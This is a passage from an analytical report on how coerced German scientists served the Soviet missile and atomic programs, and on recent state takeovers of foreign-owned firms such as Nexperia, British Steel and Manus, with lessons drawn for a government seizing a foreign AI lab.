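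| G-1, an improved V-2 | 1947 to 1949 | The whole design | Stayed on paper |
| R-14, a much larger missile | April 1949 to early 1950 | The whole design | Stayed on paper |
| Turboprop aircraft engines | Late 1940s to early 1950s | A large share of the design | Engines for a Soviet bomber |
| Uranium metal for reactors | From 1945 | Help in setting up production | Fuel for Soviet reactors |
| Gas centrifuge for enriching uranium | Late 1940s to mid-1950s | Much of the basic design | Soviet enrichment plants, and later Western ones |

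The first two V-2s launched at Kapustin Yar, a new test range, missed their targets by about 30 and 180 kilometers. The guidance specialists Magnus and Johannes Hoch helped find the fault. Each of the thirteen Germans present received a bonus of 15,000 rubles, nearly four months' pay for an engineer with a diploma.

Even copying the V-2 was slow. The Soviet Union had parts, documents, test stands and thousands of experienced workers from July 1945, but it took 27 months to launch a V-2 made of German parts and another 11 to launch a Soviet-made one. Harrison (2000) explains in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)* that this was normal for copied technology, because adapting a foreign design to local conditions usually took a major research effort and copying without adaptation usually failed. The Soviet Union could make that effort because it had its own rocket engineers, some of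 them only recently released from prison camps. Harrison also credits the German V-2 program with showing everyone else that a big long-range missile was possible.

The German designs that went beyond the V-2 fared worse. In September 1947 a Soviet scientific council reviewed the G-1, Gröttrup's improved missile, approved it and asked for more detail. A second review in December 1948 also went well. By then Gröttrup was telling his superiors that continuing was pointless unless his team could run experiments, but they never gave permission.

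The R-14 was more ambitious. In April 1949 Ustinov asked the island group for a missile that could carry three tons 3,000 kilometers, and gave the group three months. The Germans proposed a cone-shaped rocket without fins, and an underground factory from which crews could launch it. Kokonos and Johnson report that Soviet planners secretly compared it with a Soviet design, the R-3, and judged the German one better. The Soviet Union built neither missile, so its failure to build the R-14 is weak evidence about the quality of the German work.

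Brandner's group at Kuibyshev achieved more. It helped develop a line of turboprops, engines in which a gas turbine drives a propeller. That line led to the NK-12, which still powers Russia's Tu-95 bomber. The division of credit between the Germans and their Soviet chief designer, Nikolai Kuznetsov, is disputed.

The German contribution to the atomic project is also hard to measure. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, used plutonium rather than enriched uranium. But the reactors that made the plutonium needed pure uranium metal, which the chemist Nikolaus Riehl and his group had helped to produce in quantity. The Soviet state gave Riehl its highest civilian honor that year. It also gave several other Germans prizes for work on uranium enrichment. Uranium stocks found in and around Germany may have mattered as much as any of these people, since by the Soviets' own account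 the uranium saved at least a year.

The centrifuge was developed too late for the first bombs but remained in use the longest. Max Steenbeck, a German physicist, and Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, led the group that designed this simple, fast-spinning machine for enriching uranium. Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956 and rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia. Urenco, a European enrichment company, later used centrifuges based on the same work. The Soviet Union had paid for the research, but its rivals got much of the benefit after it let Zippe leave.

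German scientists taken to the Soviet Union sometimes did original work, as they did on the turboprop and the centrifuge. One likely reason is that these two groups could build and test machines, whereas the missile designers on Gorodomlya mostly produced drawings.

### From early zeal to working to rule

Many of the deportees worked hard at first, though they were angry about the move. Some wanted to finish their projects and did not much care which government paid for them. Others thought good work would get them sent home. Brandner believed this more firmly than most and imposed a strict routine on his department, partly to keep his staff from despair.

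The mood changed when people finished their projects and received bonuses and new targets, but no permission to leave. In 1947 and 1948 some of the experts on Gorodomlya began to hold back ideas and work less hard. Soviet officials suspected a deliberate attempt to make the plan fail, and responded with closer supervision and stricter working hours. Mick thinks this largely solved the problem of idleness. The measures worked less well on people who did exactly what their superiors asked and nothing more.

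By the end of 1949, it was common for the German experts, even the leaders, to withhold effort or refuse work. The director of the Kuibyshev factory reported in December that his key experts had stopped doing creative work or making suggestions. Gröttrup and most of the German group refused to help Soviet officials with a new anti-aircraft system. Riehl turned down new tasks towards the end of his stay and encouraged colleagues to do the same. Mick describes this as a strategy to convince the ministries that the experts were no longer worth keeping.

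Some of the Germans also went on strike openly. Gröttrup stopped work in April 1947, partly because he could not find out what the rest of the institute was doing, and returned to full-time work only in July. Mick found other strikes, although RussianSpaceWeb calls Gröttrup's the only protest of its kind in Stalin's Russia. At the institute NII-380, the Germans' contracts ran out in May 1949 and the director would not discuss new terms. Thirteen specialists stayed away for a week, until the ministry extended the contracts by a year. The same thing happened when that year ended.

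Political opinions did not reliably predict who would work. A Soviet report describes one specialist, whom it calls K., as a good worker, although he said he could not live among enemies. Brandner had believed in National Socialism but cooperated fully with a communist state. At another factory, German colleagues were hostile to an open antifascist who worked hard, and most of them stopped speaking to him.

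Group pressure among the Germans was one of the state's main obstacles. They had often arrived as complete teams, kept their old leaders and elected committees to bargain for them. People who worked too eagerly risked isolation, and some suffered for it later. In the 1950s, former colleagues of Brandner who had settled in West Germany kept him from getting a top job at an engineering company there. Soviet managers could weaken the teams by spreading their members among mostly Soviet groups, but they did so only when they expected better results, because the ministries cared far more about output than about politics.

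Mick's most general point is that an outsider cannot tell whether a scientist who has no new ideas is unwilling or unable to have them. The scientists at Philips had faked reports, but the Germans did not need to, because they could hold back by giving competent but unimaginative answers.

### Pay, threats and the wish to go home

Soviet officials understood this problem and relied more on rewards than on fear. In 1947 and 1948 they paid German rocket specialists much more than Soviet ones of similar rank.

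| Position at NII-88 | Monthly pay in rubles |
|---|---|
| Gröttrup, head of the German group | 8,500 |
| Magnus and others with a doctorate | 6,000 |
| German engineer with a diploma | 4,000 |
| Sergei Korolev, Soviet chief designer | 6,000 |
| Vasily Mishin, Korolev's deputy | 2,500 |
| Average Soviet engineer | About 1,000 |

These figures come from RussianSpaceWeb, but other accounts put Gröttrup's pay as low as 4,500. He also had a six-room villa near Moscow and a car with a driver until officials sent him to the island.

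The authorities punished some of the Germans, though mildly by the standards of Stalin's Soviet Union. In December 1946 officials returned Gröttrup's letter of protest and warned that they could send him to the Urals if he did not cooperate. Managers fined people for breaking work rules, and informers inside the groups reported on their conversations. Courts sentenced two alleged ringleaders of a half-day strike in 1950 to 25 years in prison each, and one employee with a "hostile attitude" received ten years. In total, the police arrested only a few dozen German experts. Mick notes that indispensable people could get away with more, and that remarks that would have sent a Soviet citizen to a labor camp usually did not send a German to one.

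The most effective threat was a delayed return home. The security ministry kept the most outspoken critics in the Soviet Union for up to two extra years, which the Germans regarded as a heavy punishment. For the same reason, an early return would have been the most valuable reward, but the state could hardly offer it to its best people because it would lose them as soon as they earned it.

In practice, cooperation often delayed a specialist's return to Germany. The specialists who agreed to join the anti-aircraft project went home several years after the last of the less willing ones. The Soviets kept leading scientists who had learned about recent Soviet work for one to five years after their projects ended, so that their knowledge would be out of date when they left. An engineer who wanted to go home therefore had good reason to avoid being useful and to stay away from anything secret.

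Secrecy also made the Germans less useful to the state. Once Soviet engineers had mastered the V-2, officials shut the Germans out of current missile projects and told them almost nothing about what happened to their proposals. Rivalry was part of the reason. Korolev saw the Germans as competitors from the start, according to Smithsonian magazine, and the engine designer Valentin Glushko kept his distance from them. Glushko's German staff ended up with jobs such as designing foundations for industrial buildings.

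In 1950 the armaments ministry cut off the island group's access to classified material and ended its work on long-range missiles. Ustinov, whose ministry set the policy of isolating the Germans, wrote that "long isolation from modern science and technology" had made them less effective, as quoted in Sandboxx's *The Soviet version of Operation Paperclip was way bigger (but less successful)*. The Soviets made some further use of the group in 1951, when young engineers came to the island for training.

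It is hard to say how much output the Soviet state lost because it had used force. The German experts were resentful, but they were also short of information and equipment and had little prospect of seeing their designs built. Free scientists might well have stopped having ideas under those conditions too. The reports that Mick quotes describe both problems, and there was no missile team that was coerced but treated as a full partner to compare them with.

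### The dispute over their value

Kokonos and Johnson make the strongest case for the Germans' importance, arguing that German work let the Soviet Union catch up with the United States in rocketry and briefly overtake it. In their account, Soviet engineers learned to build rockets by reproducing the V-2 with German help, ideas from the R-14 influenced later missiles, and a German team's work on an anti-aircraft rocket led to the Scud, a short-range missile that several countries still use. They also take the Germans' high pay and good housing as a sign that the state needed them.

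Other historians and participants think the Germans mattered little after 1947. Willy Ley, a German-born writer on rockets and a colleague of von Braun, said they built nothing for the Russians and introduced no innovations. Soviet official histories barely mentioned them, for political reasons. The Germans' high salaries are also weaker evidence than Kokonos and Johnson suggest, since they date from the period when everyone agrees the Germans were useful.

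Both sides cite Chertok. According to Kokonos and Johnson, he acknowledged that German help had saved the Soviets years of design and development. But he also wrote that the R-7, the missile that launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, had no German "birth marks". Both statements can be true, because German help saved the Soviets years in learning to build and fly the V-2, and the R-7 was a new design from nearly a decade later.

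Olaf Przybilski, a historian in Dresden, has questioned the second statement because the R-7 and a later Soviet moon rocket have conical shapes much like those Gröttrup's team had proposed. Resemblance alone does not prove copying, because engineers with similar problems often reach similar answers. But Soviet officials certainly read the German proposals, and it would be odd if they had taken nothing from them.

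Part of the disagreement comes from counting German technology and German people together. The U.S. Department of Defense's declassified *Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)* credits the capture of missile sites, weapons and scientists with giving the Soviet Union the nucleus of a missile program. That can be true even if the missiles and documents contributed more than the scientists. A 1960 CIA report was more careful, concluding that the scientists had let the Soviets get results much sooner but that the Soviets could eventually have succeeded alone.

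The evidence fits the CIA's view best. From 1945 to 1948, German specialists helped the Soviet Union copy an existing missile, which saved it time, perhaps several years. They gave much of that help before the deportation, while they were paid employees in their own country. Their influence on missiles after 1948 was probably small. The work of the German engine and centrifuge groups should be assessed separately, because those groups worked under different conditions.

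### The American program

The United States also moved German scientists, in a program known as Operation Paperclip. According to *Physicists as reparations* in Physics Today, the program aimed to use German research in fields where America was behind and to keep the scientists away from the Soviet Union. The second aim became more important as relations with Moscow got worse. At first the Western Allies took only a few hundred specialists and relied more on German documents, as Mick explains.

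Von Braun's team did far better in America than Gröttrup's did in Russia. Its members had chosen to surrender to the Americans, and von Braun worked to keep them together so that they would lead any American effort to improve the V-2. They built the army's Redstone missile, which first flew in 1953, and launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, in early 1958. Von Braun later directed the development of the Saturn V moon rocket at NASA, and team member Kurt Debus ran launches for the Apollo program.

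In 1946 it would have been hard to predict how differently the United States and the Soviet Union would later treat their German rocket engineers. Mick points out that Gröttrup then had better working conditions than von Braun and more say over his own work, because Stalin's government was already spending heavily on missiles while the American government had no plan for new ones. The American government later let von Braun's team build and fly what it designed, and gave its members a future in the country. The Soviet government reserved building and flying for its own engineers and made no effort to integrate the Germans into Soviet life.

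Comparing the American and Soviet programs does not isolate the effect of coercion, because the Americans had captured the better team as well as treating it better. The Soviet Union still launched Sputnik about four months before the United States launched Explorer 1, although the Germans in the Soviet program had been idle or gone for years. Decisions in Washington about which satellite project to support explain part of the American delay. Even so, a well-funded national program with good engineers of its own could beat one that had the world's most experienced foreign team.

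### Copying a design and inventing a new one

Coerced experts were most useful for copying. With the V-2, everybody had a finished rocket to copy, and officials could see whether a rocket had taken off and where it had landed. They could also tell when Soviet engineers had learned enough to continue alone. With a new missile, officials had nothing to compare the work against, so they could not know which ideas the island group had kept to itself. They also had few ways of punishing the group for withholding ideas.

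A similar difference would apply to a government that took over a foreign-owned AI lab. If it wanted a model about as good as one the staff had already trained, it could measure their progress by comparing the new model with the old one on standard tests. A model at that level might be enough for breakout if other countries had frozen their own development there. To get a model well beyond anything that existed, the government would depend on researchers volunteering their best ideas.

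Several features of the Soviet case would not apply to a foreign-owned AI lab. Germany had surrendered and had no government of its own, and the companies that had employed the specialists could not stop their removal. Google or Microsoft could challenge a seizure in court and cut off the office's access to company systems. The Soviet Union had also captured missiles, whereas a lab's model weights and chips may be abroad.

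Exile was the Germans' greatest grievance, but most staff of a seized lab would not be exiled. If Britain seized DeepMind, its British researchers would still live in London with their families, so they would lack the Germans' strongest motive for holding back. Foreign colleagues barred from leaving the country would be in a position much more like Gröttrup's. However, the Germans of 1945 were hungry and had few employers to choose from, whereas leading AI researchers have savings and competing job offers, and many could resign unless the state forbade it.

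A host's gains would also depend on its own experts. The Soviet Union had Korolev and Glushko, who could absorb German knowledge quickly and then wanted the Germans sidelined. A country with strong AI companies might follow the same course and need the foreign lab for only a year or two. A country without such companies would have to give the captured researchers real authority, and might therefore get more original work from them, but it would have nobody to take over if they refused to work.

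## Seizures and struggles for control of foreign-owned firms since 2020

In disputes since 2020, passwords, export controls and courts in two countries have mattered as much as physical possession. Companies facing wartime custodians or Soviet officials could not lock them out of a computer network. The best-documented recent cases involve Arm China, the Chinese joint venture of a British chip designer; Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker run from the Netherlands; British Steel, also Chinese-owned; the Russian businesses of the French dairy company Danone and the Danish brewer Carlsberg; and Manus, an AI company that Meta bought and had to give up.

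| Case | Legal lever | Time to change control | Seals, systems and supplies | Whom staff followed | What headquarters or the owner cut off | Other state's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm China, 2020 | None; the dismissed local chief stayed registered as legal representative | Nearly 23 months to remove him | He had the seal; Arm had the chip designs | Apparently the local chief, for the most part | Nothing that stopped the business | None known |
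| Nexperia, 2025 | Dutch ministerial order and separate court measures | About a week at headquarters; the Chinese units broke away within weeks | Chinese managers took the seals; headquarters had the wafers | In China, the local managers | Wafers, then office accounts | Export ban, later lawsuits and an asset freeze |
| British Steel, 2025 | Emergency act of Parliament | One day | The government paid for raw materials | The host state | Orders for raw materials | Diplomatic protest |
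| Danone and Carlsberg, 2023 | Russian presidential decree | One day on paper | State-appointed managers | The new managers | Brand licenses, in Carlsberg's case | EU power to sanction those who benefit |
| Manus, 2026 | Foreign-investment review and a reported exit ban | 109 days from review to prohibition | Meta had the data systems | The founders resumed control | Access to Meta's data | None known |

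### The company seal at Arm China

In 2018 Arm, then owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, sold 51 percent of its Chinese business to a mostly Chinese group of investors for $775 million. The joint venture licensed Arm's chip designs to Chinese customers and developed its own products, including AI processors. On June 4, 2020, its board voted seven to one to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu. Arm and Hopu, the leading Chinese investor, accused Wu of undisclosed conflicts of interest. Wu denied wrongdoing and stayed at work.

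The board could not enforce its vote because Wu was still the company's registered legal representative and had its official seal. Under Chinese law, a legal representative can sign for the company, and the company's seal on a document usually carries more weight than a signature. The board would normally have needed the seal to register Wu's successor, but Wu would not hand it over. Posts on the company's official WeChat account supported Wu, including an open letter in the employees' name that asked the Chinese government to protect the company.

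The deadlock lasted until late April 2022, when the Shenzhen authorities registered Liu Renchen as the new legal representative. A registered representative can have a new seal made, so the old one was then of little use to Wu. He continued to contest his removal, but SoftBank and the other investors now had managers they could work with.

Arm lost control of its Chinese business for almost two years without any seizure by the Chinese state, because officials left the company register unchanged. It is unclear whether they did so deliberately. It would be odd if they had simply wanted to help a Chinese manager against foreigners, since Hopu, a Chinese investor, was on Arm's side.

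Arm's strongest leverage over Arm China was its supply of new chip designs, but it could not easily cut off that supply because China was one of its largest markets. Arm China still accounted for about 24 percent of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2023. Even after Wu's departure, Arm told investors in its 2023 listing documents that neither it nor SoftBank controlled Arm China's operations.

An AI lab's owner might find it easier to act. Microsoft does not depend on its Beijing researchers to collect a quarter of its revenue, so it would lose less by cutting them off. But the Beijing office also has a legal representative and a seal, and a local manager who kept both could keep the team together by paying staff and renting the building while the host state looked for chips and money.

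### How the Netherlands took control of Nexperia

Nexperia makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, owns it through a subsidiary, Yuching Holding. China is therefore the home state in this report's terms, and the Netherlands was the host state that intervened. But Nexperia also had large factories in China that were run from its Dutch headquarters, so the Chinese government could act as a host too.

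On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, last used in 1952, against the chipmaker Nexperia. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or its future in Europe, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Normal production could continue. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that the order barred Nexperia and 30 of its entities worldwide for a year from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or personnel.

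The minister's stated reason was that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. The host state was trying to stop capabilities from leaving, and a host that feared losing an AI lab would most likely start by doing the same.

The Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, also intervened after some of Nexperia's board members asked it to investigate the company. The court first acted on October 1 and confirmed Zhang's suspension on October 7. It also appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. Wingtech later complained that the judges had made the October 1 rulings in a single day without hearing its side, according to Just Auto.

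The Amsterdam Court of Appeal denies that this was expropriation. *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, its notice of a February 2026 ruling, explains that Yuching still owns the shares and has only lost its voting majority while the case continues. The notice also states that the minister's order played no part in the decision. Wingtech could remain the nominal owner for years while others ran the company. Within about a week, in peacetime and with help from inside the company, Dutch law had therefore produced something close to the custodianships of the world wars.

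The ministerial order was easier to reverse than the court's measures. The minister suspended it on November 19, after 50 days, as a gesture towards China. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) states that the government did not decide to suspend Zhang and was not responsible for his suspension. So Wingtech did not regain control of its company when the two governments reconciled. A host government that starts a takeover through its courts may be unable to reverse it later as part of a deal.

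### How the Chinese units broke away

China's commerce ministry blocked Nexperia's exports from China on October 4, four days after the Dutch order. This was effective retaliation because about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China. Factories in Hamburg and Manchester make the wafers, the silicon discs that contain the circuits, and the Dongguan plant cuts them into chips, which it packages and tests. Car companies around the world depended on those chips, so the export ban put pressure on the Netherlands from abroad.

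The managers in China then stopped taking orders from headquarters. They told employees on WeChat to feel free to reject any "external instructions" that the unit's Chinese legal representative had not approved. They also said that the Chinese unit, not the Dutch company, would pay salaries and bonuses, according to DealStreetAsia's *Nexperia says Chinese unit operating as usual amid tensions with the Netherlands*. Employees who might have been loyal to the Dutch managers therefore had a practical reason to obey the local ones.

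In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (November 2025), headquarters also accused the Chinese managers of misappropriating the corporate seals, opening unauthorized bank accounts, telling customers to pay into them, and refusing to pay for wafers. This is one party's account of a bitter dispute, but Nexperia's later financial statements support its main point. The company removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts as of October 1, 2025, saying it no longer had actual control of them.

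No public document shows that the Chinese government ordered the managers to break away. It may not have needed to, because Wingtech, Nexperia's owner, also wanted them to. Nexperia is therefore an imperfect model for Microsoft's lab in Beijing, whose owner and headquarters are not in conflict. A local manager who defied Microsoft would have no other corporate parent to turn to and would need support from the state.

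### What each half of Nexperia could switch off

Headquarters controlled the wafers and computer accounts that the Chinese units needed. It said it kept supplying wafers throughout October 2025. Afterwards, while the Chinese unit refused to pay, headquarters sold wafers directly to some customers. It estimated that Dongguan had enough stock to operate for several months.

According to the Chinese unit's statement, headquarters disabled the office computer accounts of every employee in China on the evening of March 3, 2026, five months after the split. That disrupted the software that links customer orders to production. The unit had most of its operations running again by March 6, as Wang, Howe and Sterling reported for Reuters.

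Headquarters said it had taken protective measures but denied locking any manufacturing systems or affecting the unit's ability to finish goods, according to *Nexperia NL denies frustrating Chinese production* (Roos, 2026). It said it had acted because, since late 2025, the Chinese managers had set up their own email addresses and collaboration platform, taken hard disks out of company laptops and moved more than 100 machines needed for production to another network. China's commerce ministry took the unit's side and warned that the Dutch would be responsible for any new chip crisis, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry cautions Nexperia over actions threatening chip supply chain* (2026).

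If headquarters is right about the 100 machines, the Chinese managers had used the winter to reduce their dependence on headquarters, and the cutoff came too late to stop them. An AI company that suspected a takeover would have good reason to revoke access on the first day. But doing so would also stop its loyal staff from working, and a company may hesitate while it still hopes to settle.

Losing the wafers did more damage. The Chinese unit began looking for other suppliers in the last quarter of 2025, brought in a Chinese 12-inch wafer platform around the end of March 2026, and reached early-stage production in July and August. In August it announced that it had complete domestic supply chains for two kinds of chip after 330 days of disruption, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). That figure probably overstates the interruption,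 because it puts the start at the end of September 2025, when headquarters says it was still delivering. In September, the unit's head expected its three main product lines to have fully domestic supply chains by the end of 2026.

The Chinese unit therefore needed most of a year to replace what headquarters had supplied. It was making simple, mature products in a country with a large chip industry, and it had a finished product to copy. This fits the Soviet experience with the V-2, though the Chinese unit was faster. An AI lab without its parent's chips and weights would probably find fewer suppliers able to replace them.

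The business run from headquarters also recovered, but it is smaller than before the split. Nexperia's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $389 million, up 9.3 percent from the previous quarter, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). That is about three-quarters of its average quarterly sales in 2024, before the split. The company has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and at outside manufacturers. Losing the Chinese units led to one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, including a $448 million write-down of goodwill, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

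### Two sets of courts

By late 2026 the dispute had largely moved to the courts, and each side had won in its own country. In May, Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its managers in China for 8 billion yuan, and in August a court in Dongguan froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan. Nexperia (2026) said that the freeze covered shares in Chinese subsidiaries and did not affect daily operations. This is plausible, because Nexperia had already lost control of those subsidiaries.

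Nexperia's Dutch company is the registered owner of the group's patents and trademarks worldwide, but a Chinese court issued a judgment that would limit Nexperia's ability to enforce its intellectual property rights. On November 2, a court in The Hague barred the Chinese unit from using that judgment in the European Union, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). The Dutch order does not stop the Chinese unit from using the patented technology in Dongguan.

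On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese unit to stop interfering with the business. It also told Wingtech to withdraw two claims in Dongguan. In one, Wingtech demanded that the Dutch investigation end. In the other, it asked for all the shares in Nexperia's Dutch company, without payment, if the investigation went ahead. Fines can reach €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China.

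The same article describes a possible permanent split. Wingtech says the officials appointed by the Dutch court proposed a "Two Circles" structure that would leave Wingtech with the Chinese companies and give outside investors control of the rest. The officials deny that they are currently trying to divide the company, but they may look for investors. They also argue that returning control to Wingtech could endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries. The interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November that the two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

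After 14 months, each government had a working but weakened part of the company in its jurisdiction. A British takeover of DeepMind could split the lab in a similar way, leaving the researchers in London and the models and data centers under California's control. Britain would find it harder to replace the models and data centers than to replace wafers.

### British Steel and the one-day law

Jingye, a Chinese steelmaker, bought British Steel out of insolvency in 2020. In March 2025 it proposed closing the company's two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, in the north of England, saying they were losing £700,000 a day. Talks about government support failed. Ministers said Jingye had refused to buy enough raw materials and was trying to cancel existing orders. A blast furnace that runs out of fuel and cools can be very expensive or impossible to restart, so the government had only days to act.

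Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act on Saturday, April 12. It lets ministers direct how a steel company uses its assets, send officials into its premises by force if necessary, and act in the company's place if it disobeys. Managers who ignore an order risk up to two years in prison. The government seized control of management, but Jingye remained the owner.

British Steel's staff helped the state. On the morning of the vote, before the law was in force, workers reportedly stopped Jingye representatives from entering important parts of the site. Within days, Allan Bell, already a British Steel executive, became interim chief executive. Officials found coal and iron ore, and the furnaces stayed lit. As at Ford-Werke in 1941, the state used a manager who already knew the plant, and it did not have to train anyone to make steel.

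By the end of 2025, running British Steel had cost the government more than £200 million, and Jingye still owned the company while ministers discussed its future. A government can take over a loss-making plant in a day, but it then has to fund the losses, and a frontier AI lab would need far more money than a steelworks.

China's government protested and warned Britain against politicizing the dispute, but it did not impose anything like the Nexperia export ban, possibly because it had less to withhold. British Steel made its steel in Scunthorpe, could buy raw materials from other countries, and did not depend on any Jingye factory in China. The United States would have much more leverage over DeepMind, which relies on Google's computing systems.

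The British Steel case is better evidence of how quickly a state can take control of a firm than of whether the staff will cooperate. The steelworkers were defending their jobs against an owner who wanted to close the plant, and the state asked them to do the same work as before. Researchers at DeepMind would have neither of these reasons to welcome officials, unless a restraint regime had made Google stop their work.

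### State managers at Danone and Carlsberg

Danone and Carlsberg were both trying to leave Russia when the state took control of their businesses there. Danone had been looking for a buyer since late 2022, and Carlsberg announced in June 2023 that it had signed an agreement to sell Baltika, Russia's largest brewer. On July 16, 2023, President Vladimir Putin put both businesses under the "temporary management" of the federal property agency.

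The legal basis was a decree from that April, which allowed such measures in response to unfriendly acts by foreign states. The decree was partly retaliation for Germany putting the German subsidiaries of the Russian energy companies Gazprom and Rosneft under trusteeship in 2022. Russia first used it against the Russian power businesses of Germany's Uniper and Finland's Fortum. Danone and Carlsberg had nothing to do with the German measures. A foreign-owned AI lab could similarly become a target because of something its home state had done in another industry.

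The new managers had good political connections. Yakub Zakriev, a Chechen minister and a relative of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, took over Danone's Russian business. Taimuraz Bolloev, an acquaintance of Putin who had run Baltika years earlier, returned to run it. The dairies and breweries continued to operate. Their workers, suppliers and customers were Russian, so a change of management did not have to interrupt production.

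Carlsberg's main remaining leverage was its brands. In October 2023 it ended the licenses that let Baltika make and sell its products, and its chief executive said of the Russian authorities, "they have stolen our business in Russia". Baltika went to Russian courts to keep using the brands. In November the police detained two senior Baltika executives in a case about the transfer of intellectual property rights to Carlsberg. Other local managers would have seen the arrests as a warning against helping the parent company move anything out of the country.

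The EU responded in December 2023, five months after the takeover, by giving itself the power to sanction people who benefited from the forced transfer of European companies' Russian subsidiaries. Danone completed a sale at a steep discount to a Russian buyer in May 2024. Carlsberg sold Baltika in December 2024 to a company owned by two Baltika employees, in a deal that also settled the legal disputes. The Russian state ended its management of both businesses so that the sales could go through.

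The owners therefore got some money after 10 and 17 months, on terms they were unlikely to have chosen otherwise. Temporary management gave the host a strong bargaining position. The same pressure could work on an AI company, which might trade access to technology for the release of detained managers or the return of its remaining assets. But neither case shows a state getting difficult new work out of the staff it had taken over. The workers who made yogurt under a new director were doing much the same work as before.

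### Manus and the pull of people in China

Manus is the only AI company among these cases. Its product, launched in March 2025, is an agent that browses the internet, writes reports and does other tasks for users. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). On December 29, Manus announced it was joining Meta.

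The Chinese authorities did not accept that Manus had left China. Their commerce ministry announced a review of the deal on January 8, 2026. Chambers, a legal publisher, points out that the deal was on its face between an American buyer and a Singapore company, outside China. But officials noted that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had said it would close Manus's remaining Chinese operations.

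In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders to Beijing. Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible violations of investment rules, then told them they could travel within China but not leave it. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes these details to the Financial Times, which cited three unnamed sources. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said the next day that he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

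If the report is right, moving the company's registration, staff and technology abroad was not enough to protect it, because two people it needed could still be summoned. They apparently went to the meeting voluntarily. A company can tell employees not to travel to a country, but it is harder to make them cut ties with family, friends and business partners there.

On April 27 the commission prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. Its public statement was one line long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The commission acted under China's 2021 rules for reviewing foreign investment on security grounds. Kenneth Zhou, a partner at a Beijing law firm, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that this was probably the first publicly reported use of those rules to prohibit a foreign takeover in China's AI sector.

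Meta complied with the order, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the acquisition. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that in early September Manus was operating independently again under its founders. The reversal took about four months from the order, roughly as long as the review and decision.

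Deleting files and separating networks could not remove what Meta's engineers had learned from Manus since December. Similarly, a host state that had to return an AI lab could give back the office and the computers but would still know whatever the researchers had explained to it.

In the Manus case, China used its power to stop a foreign company from acquiring technology and staff, not to make the founders work for the state. The case supports the claim that China can keep AI experts within its reach and undo a company's attempt to leave, but it provides no evidence about how good the experts' research would be if officials directed it.

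### Travel limits on other AI researchers

The Manus founders may be the best-known Chinese AI experts to face travel restrictions, but milder limits were reported earlier. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly worried that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the American government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway were supposed to report their plans before leaving and their activities after returning.

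The Information, a technology news site, reported in March 2025 that some research staff at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had handed in their passports to its parent company. Such an arrangement needs no court order, border alert, or announcement by the company or the state, because employees who want to keep a well-paid job hand over their passports themselves.

Both reports relied on unnamed sources and concerned people working for Chinese companies. They do not show that officials have restricted anyone at Microsoft Research Asia, but they make it less likely that Chinese officials would have to invent a ban on departures in a crisis. If officials wanted to keep Microsoft's researchers from accepting another offer to relocate, they could start with informal advice and use the formal powers in the exit and counterespionage laws only against those who ignored it.

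Informal travel limits also have drawbacks for the state. Researchers learn from conferences and from colleagues abroad, and Soviet officials eventually admitted that isolation had made their German specialists less useful. A short travel ban would have little such effect on researchers with internet access and strong colleagues nearby, but it might still persuade a talented graduate to build a career abroad before becoming important enough to need permission to travel.

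### What a few prominent cases can and cannot show

The British Steel case shows that a democracy does not always need months to take over the management of a foreign-owned company. After Nexperia, an AI company also can't assume that being the registered owner of its technology will let it control a branch whose local managers hold the company seals and pay the staff.

These disputes became famous because somebody resisted. A company that quietly complied with a government's demands, or a government that considered a takeover and decided against it, would not have generated two years of court filings. Counting the famous cases would therefore exaggerate how often takeovers turn into public fights, and would reveal very little about how often secret compulsion succeeds.

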